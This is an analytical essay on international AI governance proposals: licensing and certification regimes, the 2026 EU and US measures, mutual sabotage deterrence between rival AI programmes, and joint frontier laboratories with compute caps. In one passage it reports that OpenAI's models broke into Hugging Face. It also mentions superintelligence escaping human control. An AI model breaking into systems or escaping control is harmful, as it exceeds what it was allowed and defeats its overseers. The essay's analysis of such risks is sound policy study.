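The International AI Organization (IAIO) that Trager and colleagues propose would set minimum standards and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. It would not license companies itself. Civil aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It leaves enforcement to national bodies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ban a country's airlines from flying to the US if that country falls short. The threat of a ban gives governments a good reason to oversee their airlines competently.

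Certifying countries also helps to protect secrets, because American officials would inspect American companies and the IAIO would not need to see how those companies trained their models. Smaller countries could ask the IAIO to inspect companies for them. Belfield prefers an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This agency would monitor companies and data centres itself, first remotely and perhaps one day in person. It would be more likely to notice a national regulator that ignored violations, but it would also give foreign officials more chances to learn trade secrets.

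Neither body would have much power of its own, so both proposals rely on trade. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, certified countries would refuse any product that contains or was made with AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting chips to that country. A government might have to pass these trade rules to get its own certificate. This would solve a common problem with international agreements, in which each member hopes another will bear the cost of punishing a violator. The punishment would already be in every member's law, so governments would have to act to avoid imposing it. But if one or two very large markets left, the other members might drop the requirement too.

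Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. It could start with very few members, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain. Belfield thinks that stockpiling would not help a country for long, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. But if an intelligence explosion is near, the chips a country already has might be enough.

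### Two companies, one with a certified government

Suppose two companies each want to use 100,000 H100s for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's. Each run would take nearly five months. One company is in a certified country and the other is not. All the main chip-producing countries have joined the agreement.

| | Company in a certified country | Company in an uncertified country |
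|---|---|---|
| What it may buy | New chips, or computing time in a licensed data centre | No new advanced chips from members, and no time in their data centres |
| What it may train | The planned model, once the regulator approves | Anything its own government allows, if it can find the chips |
| Where it may sell | In all certified countries, if the model passes its tests | At home and in other uncertified countries |

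The second company could start at once if it already had 100,000 chips, but if it had none, its exemption from the safety rules would help it very little. The agreement would therefore be very effective against a new company in a small country that hoped to become a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven.

It would be less effective against China, which has a large home market and makes some AI chips. A Chinese company could also publish its model's weights for people in certified countries to download. Those countries' governments could ban companies from selling the model, but a customs officer could hardly tell whether the designers of an imported car had used it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

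If the United States offered China chips in exchange for certification, China would do better to accept. Belfield, writing in 2024, argues that this offer would improve on the American export controls of the time, which gave China no way to regain access to the chips. But the United States introduced those controls to limit what China could build, and American chips would make China a stronger rival even if it met every safety standard. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely.

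### What exists in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to a licensing regime. In August it began to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. It can also order a provider to withdraw the model, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

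The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion, about 15 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in three months. Losing the European market would be a much more serious penalty.

But a company needs no permit to train a model or to start selling it in Europe. The Commission can act only after it notices a problem, and it has limited means to do either. Yicai quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect.

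The United States relies on voluntary measures. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, companies can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to CGTN (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety campaign group the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but wanted the government to have the power "to block the release" of systems that threatened national security.

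On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check again. A committee of independent directors should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

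The reports go to the company's own board, similar to how a large company checks its accounts. They could help directors who want to know what their engineers are doing, but no regulator can act on them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also preparing a standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies may call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting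 incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has announced how it would enforce its standards.

The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry runs to police stockbrokers. FINRA can end a broker's career because federal law obliges most brokerage firms to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Without a law requiring membership, a company expelled by the new authority could carry on as before. Meta might never join, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

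| Part of a licence | EU AI Act | White House Accord | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application before training | None | None | None announced |
| Evidence of safety | Required by law | Internal monitoring | Testing standards |
| Outside testing | The Commission may evaluate models | An independent auditor | Certified auditors |
| Power to refuse a permit | None | None | None announced |
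| Continuing oversight | The Commission can demand information | Company staff and directors | Incident reports |
| Suspension | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | None | None announced |

None of the three can stop a training run before it begins. They also lack the international half of the proposal, because nobody certifies the regulators and no country's chip supply depends on how it regulates AI.

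Australia may go further. In November its government announced plans for six safety duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there, and for a regulator that could impose large penalties. It has not said when it will introduce the law (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*). Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more experience testing frontier models than most governments, wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

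In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that the government be able to block AI models that fail safety tests. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He compares this with the FAA's power over aircraft.

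### Could companies or governments weaken the rules?

A regulator that depends on companies for its information and expertise may come to see things their way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Having another regulator can help, as it did when China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did.

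If there were several national regulators, a company would have to persuade all of them before it could sell a dangerous model everywhere. China could ground Boeing's planes because Chinese airlines were flying them, but a foreign regulator would have no such power over a model that an American company used only in its own laboratories.

The IAIO might not notice the problem either, because Trager and colleagues would deny it access to the leading companies' secrets. They suggest that its board include technical experts and civil society representatives as well as governments. This would make it harder for the industry to control the standards but would do little about a national regulator that applied good standards badly. Belfield's inspectors would have a better chance of detecting this.

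Governments could also abuse the power to refuse approval. A president might delay a model because its maker had criticised him, or approve a friend's model too easily. Amodei would allow refusals only over the four dangers he lists, and he wants protection against political favouritism, but courts might still need months to overturn an unfair decision.

Countries may also compete to attract AI companies by regulating them leniently. The trade rules work well against a small country that does this, but poorly against the United States, which has the leading companies and most of the computing power. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, but both depend on American technology and military protection. If the United States did not want strict licensing, the IAIO would probably have to lower its standards or do without its most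 important member.

### Who could still enter the market?

Licences can protect established companies from new ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning the body that would write standards for their future competitors. Smaller American developers already have a similar complaint about the government. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that they were unhappy about an unpublished federal framework for frontier models. It is very hard for a small company to design a product to meet rules it has not seen.

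Belfield replies that a compute threshold would exempt small companies, and that paperwork would cost little compared with a frontier training run. This is convincing for a run that costs billions of dollars, but less convincing if regulators lower the threshold to catch efficient models, because companies with much smaller budgets would then face the same paperwork. Governments could reduce the problem by publishing the rules and paying for the tests.

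Developers that publish their weights would have more trouble. Trager and colleagues want licences to require protection against unauthorised copying and some kinds of further training. A company that lets everyone download its model cannot provide that protection. Strict licensing would therefore probably stop developers from releasing open-weight models above the threshold, which would remove one of the main checks on the largest companies.

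### Would licensed developers still race?

Licensing would reduce the risks that competitors take more than it would slow them down. A company that passes the tests still wants to be first, and it can prepare its next model while the regulator examines the last one. Boeing and Airbus, for example, still compete even though regulators must certify their aircraft.

A licence would slow every developer down if it required something that no company could yet do. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had reached the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs. If regulators had required the fifth level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, they would have had to refuse every application. Licensing would then have worked as a pause until a company reached that level.

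Regulators would find it hard to refuse every company a licence, because doing so could lose the country its lead in AI, not just disappoint one company's shareholders. An international standard would make refusal easier if every major AI power had to apply it at the same time. Otherwise each regulator would feel pressure to approve a model because a foreign regulator was about to approve one.

The proposals also differ on when a company would need permission. Amodei's proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block a model's deployment but would not require a permit before training. A company that could not sell a model might still use it to help build the next one. Belfield's permits would come before training, so a regulator could stop a dangerous model from being built. The permit would also need to cover how the company used the model internally.

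Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their proposal because they expect progress on military arms control to be slower and more difficult. They hope that civilian rules would give governments practice for later military agreements. Until such agreements existed, a government could enforce every condition of its companies' licences while continuing the race in a military laboratory.

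## Mutual deterrence between rival AI programmes

A secret military laboratory could ignore every licence and cap, but a foreign government could still threaten to wreck it, even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a plan around this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

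### How the threat is supposed to work

Under MAIM, each major power watches its rivals' AI projects and sabotages any that looks like a bid for dominance. It does so because a rival that built superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it kept control of it, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Promises would do little to reassure rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that Russia would not feel safe just because the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

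The sabotage would escalate in stages, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If every government expects this, none should start the forbidden project, though all can continue less threatening AI work.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Oscar Delaney considers the case in which the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. He therefore puts the chance of all three at about 25 per cent. A commenter who thought low-level sabotage much more likely put the overall chance at about 60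 per cent. These are personal guesses, but they show that deterrence can fail at several points.

### Seeing a rival's project

Governments can only respond to projects they know about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was about to build superintelligence, which could start a needless war. Or they might miss a new kind of model that needed few chips, which could let a rival win the race. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors.

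Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat for developers to put them underground easily. They also say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, which helps foreign spies. But an analyst can't tell from the size of a building what the chips inside are doing. An analyst who judged models by the size of their training runs would have underestimated most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

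Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would begin with ordinary spying and add inspections later. That works if spying alone can make the first threats believable. This is easier to do against American companies than against Chinese ones, because China's government has far more freedom to watch for foreign agents.

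### Recognising the forbidden step

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", their name for fully automated AI research. AI that only assists human researchers would not count.

Abecassis doubts that anyone could enforce this line, because a developer could approach it gradually. Each new model might do slightly more of the research, and no single improvement would seem worth a war. A company trying only to build a better programming assistant would probably also make its AI better at AI research. AI already plays a growing role in building its successors, which was one of Amodei's reasons for proposing a slowdown. An analyst in Beijing would have found it hard to say in which month that role became a reason to attack.

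AI researchers are also divided about such red lines. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that worries people. Another, at a frontier company, thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think that a red line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody seems willing to test the threshold. A state could also start with minor sabotage to show that its rival had gone too far. This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but the comparison is weak in one respect, because everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power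 grid, whereas a government might not know that a rival had automated its research, and the rival might sincerely deny it.

### Having time to act

Even a clear red line is useless if a project can cross it and become safe from attack before anyone responds. Abecassis thinks a recursion could plausibly move too fast for rivals to identify and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

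Suppose an American project automates its research on day 0 and needs ten weeks to build an AI that can protect it from sabotage. Chinese intelligence takes two weeks to notice and three more to confirm what has happened, and China's leaders take another week to decide and strike. They can strike on day 42, four weeks before the project is protected on day 70. An American government that knew this would have good reason not to start. But if the project needs only four weeks, it is protected by day 28, two weeks before China can strike. China's threat would then be empty, even with the same weapons and determination.

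| What China does | Day it strikes the data centres | If the project needs 10 weeks | If the project needs 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the breakthrough, then strikes | 42 | 28 days to spare | 14 days late |
| Strikes without confirming | 21 | 49 days to spare | 7 days to spare |
| Confirms, then tries two smaller attacks and waits two weeks after each | 70 | No time to spare | 42 days late |

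These numbers are invented, but they show why speed makes the threat dangerous as well as unreliable. If China expected the project to need only four weeks, its only useful choice would be to attack before it was sure. The United States might fear such an attack even if it had automated nothing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) gave an early warning of this danger, "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

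Gradual escalation gives the other side a chance to back down, but the pauses to see whether it will back down use up time. To make up for this, the smaller attacks would have to delay the project by at least as long as the pauses lasted. For instance, if the two attacks in the last row delayed the project by five weeks in total, China would again have 35 days to spare in the ten-week case.

Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. If China objected when a rival began a data centre that took a year to build, it would have months to investigate and negotiate. This would delay many useful kinds of AI as well as the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that recursion may prove too late a red line, and say that inspections could then help states enforce earlier ones.

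### Stopping the project

Abecassis thinks sabotage would probably delay an AI project without ending it, since developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version. He cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. He had not yet seen a game in which cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development.

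Physical attacks would also have to hit many targets. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case when they argue that powerful states could block the supply chain for AI hardware for months or years, although chips already installed would keep working.

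A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project an enemy destroys, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival refused all demands for openness, other states would also learn something about its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but slowing a race is much less than the word "assured" implies.

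The attacker could steal the model instead of damaging it. One of MAIM's defenders, commenting on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney), said that theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft would prevent one country from dominating the other, but it would also create a second copy of a dangerous model.

### Avoiding retaliation

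The threat also depends on what the target would do next. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration declared in 2018 that it might respond with a nuclear strike to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. China's leaders might decide that American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war. A missile attack would be even riskier because, as Delaney points out, the United States apparently could not tell whether China's long-range missiles were carrying conventional or nuclear warheads.

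Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage a form of self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect governments to come to agree. They compare such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States, China and Russia could all respond with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

They also argue that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody knows who is responsible. Anonymity would make retaliation harder, but it would also make the sabotage a poor warning, because the target might not know whose red line it had crossed or whom to negotiate with. A state would have to reveal itself to make a clear demand, and that would bring back the risk of retaliation.

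### What nuclear deterrence had that MAIM lacks

Nuclear deterrence rested on second-strike forces, such as missiles on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's cities. Neither superpower had to strike first to protect itself, because each could wait to confirm an attack and still retaliate. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, since it depends on attacking before a rival finishes its project. The longer a government waits, the less able it may be to stop that project.

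| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| Evidence | Missiles in flight or explosions | Intelligence about research |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| Effect of waiting | The victim can still retaliate | The project may become impossible to stop |
| Likely damage | Destruction of the attacker's country | Delay, unless the conflict escalates |

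Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they never meant MAIM to work in the same way as MAD. The ability to sabotage a rival doesn't have to survive a first strike, because sabotage isn't a response to one. This answers the complaint that MAIM fails to copy MAD, but the pressure to act early remains. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM conceded that poor visibility and doubts about whether attacks would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

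Existing nuclear forces might provide some of the deterrence that second-strike forces provided in the Cold War. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and disconnect its control systems from outside networks, and the attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation. A country that lost the AI race could therefore still inflict unacceptable damage on an invader.

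If Fearon is right, a government has less reason to attack a rival's data centres and more reason to fear the consequences. His argument is less reassuring about superintelligence that escapes human control, because threats to destroy cities might not deter such a system. Leaders might also panic even if the experts were right. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

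Mazarr proposes reducing the temptation to attack by making AI systems and society harder to damage. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to sabotage each other's progress, and would protect and disperse their data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, and state that their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI. Both plans might prevent a war over the race, but neither would end the race.

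Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres to stay vulnerable, on the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that each superpower remained exposed to the other's weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the related point that states could deliberately increase their ability to monitor and sabotage rival projects. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest of RAND's five security levels, since it would keep out foreign governments. A strict licensing regime might require that level. A country that left its best models open to foreign intelligence services would also risk letting in more dangerous intruders.

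### Threats in support of a treaty

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would build the threat of sabotage into an international institution. The proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier computing power at a few monitored sites, starting with existing data centres. It would supervise all AI research above a compute threshold and could cut off members that broke the rules. The sites would be far from cities, so a state could disable them with less risk to civilians.

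The organisation would in effect be a sole international developer that its members could shut down from outside. A minority of members, for example around 30 per cent, could trigger remote off-switches. As a last resort, a capable state could attack a site alone, for instance if someone had seized control of the organisation. Intelsat for AGI also includes kill switches, but here states would keep additional means of enforcement that did not depend on the project's own equipment.

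Shared sites would make deterrence much easier in some respects. Members would not need to find a hidden laboratory or fire a missile. If monitors noticed the breakthrough in the earlier example within three days and members took a week to vote, they could switch off the computers on day 10, well before it was too late to stop even the four-week project. But members would still have to agree on what counted as a forbidden step, and switching off the shared computers would not stop a copy of the model from running elsewhere.

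A low voting threshold prevents a majority from protecting a dangerous project, but in an organisation with nine members, it could also let three stop everyone's work and demand concessions. Because so much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, several of the first sites would probably be there. Attacking one of them would still mean attacking a nuclear power, even if the treaty allowed it.

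France, Britain and other European countries would press the United States and China to join a cooperative framework by announcing in advance, in deliberately vague terms, when they might act against AI development outside it. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, which makes them harder to ignore. But they would be threatening their most important ally, the United States, which might reasonably doubt that they meant it.

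Deterrence would probably not last without an agreement of some kind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI but not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. A commenter on Delaney's review calculated that if training costs fell to a third each year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $4 million five years later. A government could hide a project of that size. If developers also learned to block cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable.

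Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold "for some years", until states can move to a system that they can verify better. On their account, then, deterrence is a temporary measure that gives states a reason to negotiate an endgame and a way to enforce one.

A threat of sabotage would be a better reason to negotiate if the state making it also offered to limit its own AI. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to settle if China agreed to slow down too. Even then, an American president might refuse, because accepting the offer could look like giving in to blackmail.

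## A joint frontier laboratory with capped national developers

Under a tiered regime, only a joint laboratory could develop AI above a set limit, while national developers could continue below it. Governments could then end the race without closing their own AI companies, and countries that distrust the joint laboratory would still have some AI of their own. But someone would have to set the limit and keep adjusting it as AI improves.

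### Where the line would go

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compare several tiered proposals, most of which define the tiers by the size of a training run. Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and forbid even that laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, in *Taking control* (2023), would reserve runs above 10^24 FLOP for the joint laboratory and have regulators supervise companies above a lower "danger threshold". Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define the tiers by level of risk instead of compute.

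| Proposal | Where the joint laboratory takes over | What nobody may build |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP | Anything above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP | No separate limit |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Above "tolerable" risk | Anything of "unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist |
| Intelsat for AGI | 10^27 FLOP, with exceptions | No separate limit |

The older limits now look very low. Training Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of, took about 20 times as much computing as Bilge would allow even the joint laboratory. Intelsat for AGI sets its limit for national developers 10,000 times higher than Bilge's, at about twice the computing used to train Grok 4.

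### The 10^27 rule

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a developer in a member country may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP only if the joint project approves the run and the developer accepts oversight to check that it is not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Non-members that want to stay in good standing also need the project's permission for such runs.

The rule does not restrict AI research below the approval threshold. This is a serious gap, because companies already use AI to help build new models, and even Grok 4's training run was only about half the size that would need approval. A company could legally train a model of that size solely to automate AI research. If that were enough to start an intelligence explosion, the explosion could start outside the joint laboratory without anyone breaking the treaty.

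The project could move the line as it learned more about what AI can do, or as algorithms improved. The draft's list of major decisions includes neither moving the line nor approving a run. The United States could therefore decide both with its 52 per cent of the votes, unless members treated them as amendments or enforcement, which need two-thirds. It could, for example, approve an American company's run and refuse a Japanese company's.

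### A company just below the line

Suppose a Canadian company has 300,000 H100s and plans a training run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the run would take 87 days. The company would need no approval and could train any kind of model, but it would exceed the cap if the run continued for another ten days.

Whether it was below the limit would depend on which computing counted. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether to count only pretraining or to add later training and the computing a model uses to answer questions. If the company spent another 2 × 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning, it would be over the limit if later training counted and under it if only pretraining did. The draft treaty does not specify which method to use.

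Because Canada would be a member, the company could buy the most advanced chips. It could also buy non-voting shares in the joint project and pay to use any models the project had opened to customers. It would use them through an API, which lets customers send questions to a model without receiving its weights. The company could not get the weights unless two-thirds of the votes favoured releasing them.

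The company would then be both a customer of the joint project and its competitor. It might give up training large models because the project sold better ones. Or it might train its own model on the answers it bought, to copy some of the better model's abilities with much less computing. The project could restrict what its customers asked, but answers that are very useful to honest customers are also very useful for training a copy.

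Suppose researchers find a way to train equally capable models with a fifth of the computing, and on day 50 of the company's run the project lowers the threshold to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company, which passed that point on day 20, would have to stop, or apply for approval and accept oversight. The draft does not say what should happen to unfinished runs, or to models that were legal when a company trained them. At the price MIRI gives for H100s in 2025, the company's chips cost about $9 billion. It could still use them to serve customers, but its investors would want some assurance about the threshold before paying for more.

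Advance notice would help the company plan, but it would also let every developer rush to start a large run before the change. Governments could instead let existing runs finish under inspection and apply the new limit to later runs. They would also have to decide how often to review the limit. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty has its members meet at least once a year, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviews as often as every couple of months. Frequent reviews would help the limit keep up with better algorithms but make it very hard for a company to plan a three-month run.

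### GUARD and the remote-worker test

*A Narrow Path* relies on more than a count of operations. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti describes what amounts to three tiers. Private companies would work under licences. GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would do more advanced work under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. Nobody would build superintelligence for at least 20 years.

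Regulators would also compare AI systems with people who work remotely by computer. A system that outperformed these workers would count as having crossed the compute threshold, even if it was trained efficiently enough to stay under the FLOP limit. But regulators would have to decide which remote workers to compare a model with, since one that beats translators may be much less dangerous than one that beats AI engineers. They would also learn the result only after the company had trained the model.

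Another rule would limit the computing power in each data centre, so that a company could not quickly exceed its limit in secret. If the Canadian company could keep only 30,000 H100s at one site, a run of 10^27 FLOP there would take more than two and a half years. The company could link several sites over the internet, but Miotti points out that slow connections make this inefficient.

Countries that signed the agreement would receive GUARD's results once researchers had proved them safe. The interviewer asked whether a country such as Nigeria would get them, since many discoveries have both good and bad uses. Miotti accepted that misuse would remain a problem. A much stronger AlphaFold, for example, could help someone design a pathogen. GUARD might therefore share some results only with member governments, which could leave a company under the cap without access to the discoveries most useful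 to it.

### A line based on what the AI can do

MacAskill's narrower monopoly would cover only large training runs with dangerous aims, such as automating AI research. Other developers could still train equally large models for other purposes. He wants governments to speed up some of these models, an approach he calls differential AI development. In Forethought's note on the subject, he lists AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, negotiation and rapid teaching. Ideally, such systems would be superhuman in their fields, as AI already is at chess, before anyone built more dangerous ones. Leaders would then have better advice while AI was changing the world very fast.

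Governments could pay for this work through grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy an AI system that met a set standard. MacAskill thinks it would often be good for a rival country to have these systems too. If both sides had AI that could find mutually beneficial treaties, they might agree on more of them.

MacAskill describes two ways to enforce the line. Companies could need permission for every run above the size threshold, and get it only if the project trusted them and they accepted oversight. Or they could train without asking, but could not legally make a large model that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. He calls the first method, which the draft treaty uses, more restrictive and the second riskier.

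Few companies could afford training runs of this size, so the project could audit a model's abilities at regular intervals during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company. A company that cheated could lose the right to train models, and its managers could go to prison. MacAskill thinks enforcement could work without an exact definition of the forbidden abilities, much as courts punish financial fraud without a complete list of the ways to commit it.

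The comparison with fraud is only partly convincing. A fraudster usually knows that he is deceiving somebody, whereas a company could cross this line by accident. One reader asked MacAskill how he would define the forbidden ability, and *A Narrow Path* had the same difficulty defining what its rule against AIs improving other AIs covered. Its authors told a reader who found the rule too onerous that it applied only to "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Another reader pointed out that this seemed to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

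A developer could try to keep a model harmless by controlling what it learned. Miotti suggests that a company could show its model knew no chemistry by leaving chemistry out of its training data. AI research would be harder to leave out, because it depends on programming and mathematics, which have many other uses. A good forecasting model would also need to reason about evidence, as a researcher does. Somebody could later add the missing knowledge with a little further training.

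In Forethought's summary of the proposal, MacAskill himself says he is uncertain whether it is technically feasible. He thinks slightly more risk from dangerous abilities could still be worth accepting in return for the helpful ones. That seems reasonable if developers can mostly separate the two kinds of ability. If they can't, the project would have to refuse most large training runs, which would in practice be a limit on size again.

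### How wide should the gap be?

If the joint laboratory is only slightly ahead, national developers can overtake it with better methods. Suppose these methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The table shows how long a developer at the line would need to match the laboratory's best model. The last column assumes that there is no cap and that the developer can also increase its computing fivefold each year.

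| Laboratory's largest run compared with the developer's | Time to match it, with a fixed cap | Time to match it, without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as large | 12 months | 5 months |
| 10 times as large | 25 months | 10 months |
| 100 times as large | 50 months | 20 months |

On these assumptions, a tenfold gap and a fixed cap would let the joint laboratory pause for about two years, roughly the extra time Amodei hopes to gain for alignment research. National developers would catch up sooner if they stole its methods or learned from its models. Governments could keep the gap from closing by cutting the cap to a third of its previous level each year, but they would have to tell their own companies to train smaller models every year.

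A very wide gap would give countries a reason to leave. Their companies would sell much weaker products than the laboratory's, and their armed forces would depend on an institution they might not control. The laboratory could ease these problems by selling access to most of what it built, letting countries use much better AI than they were allowed to train. But this would help less with a government that wanted the abilities the laboratory withheld, such as automated AI research or cyberattack skills.

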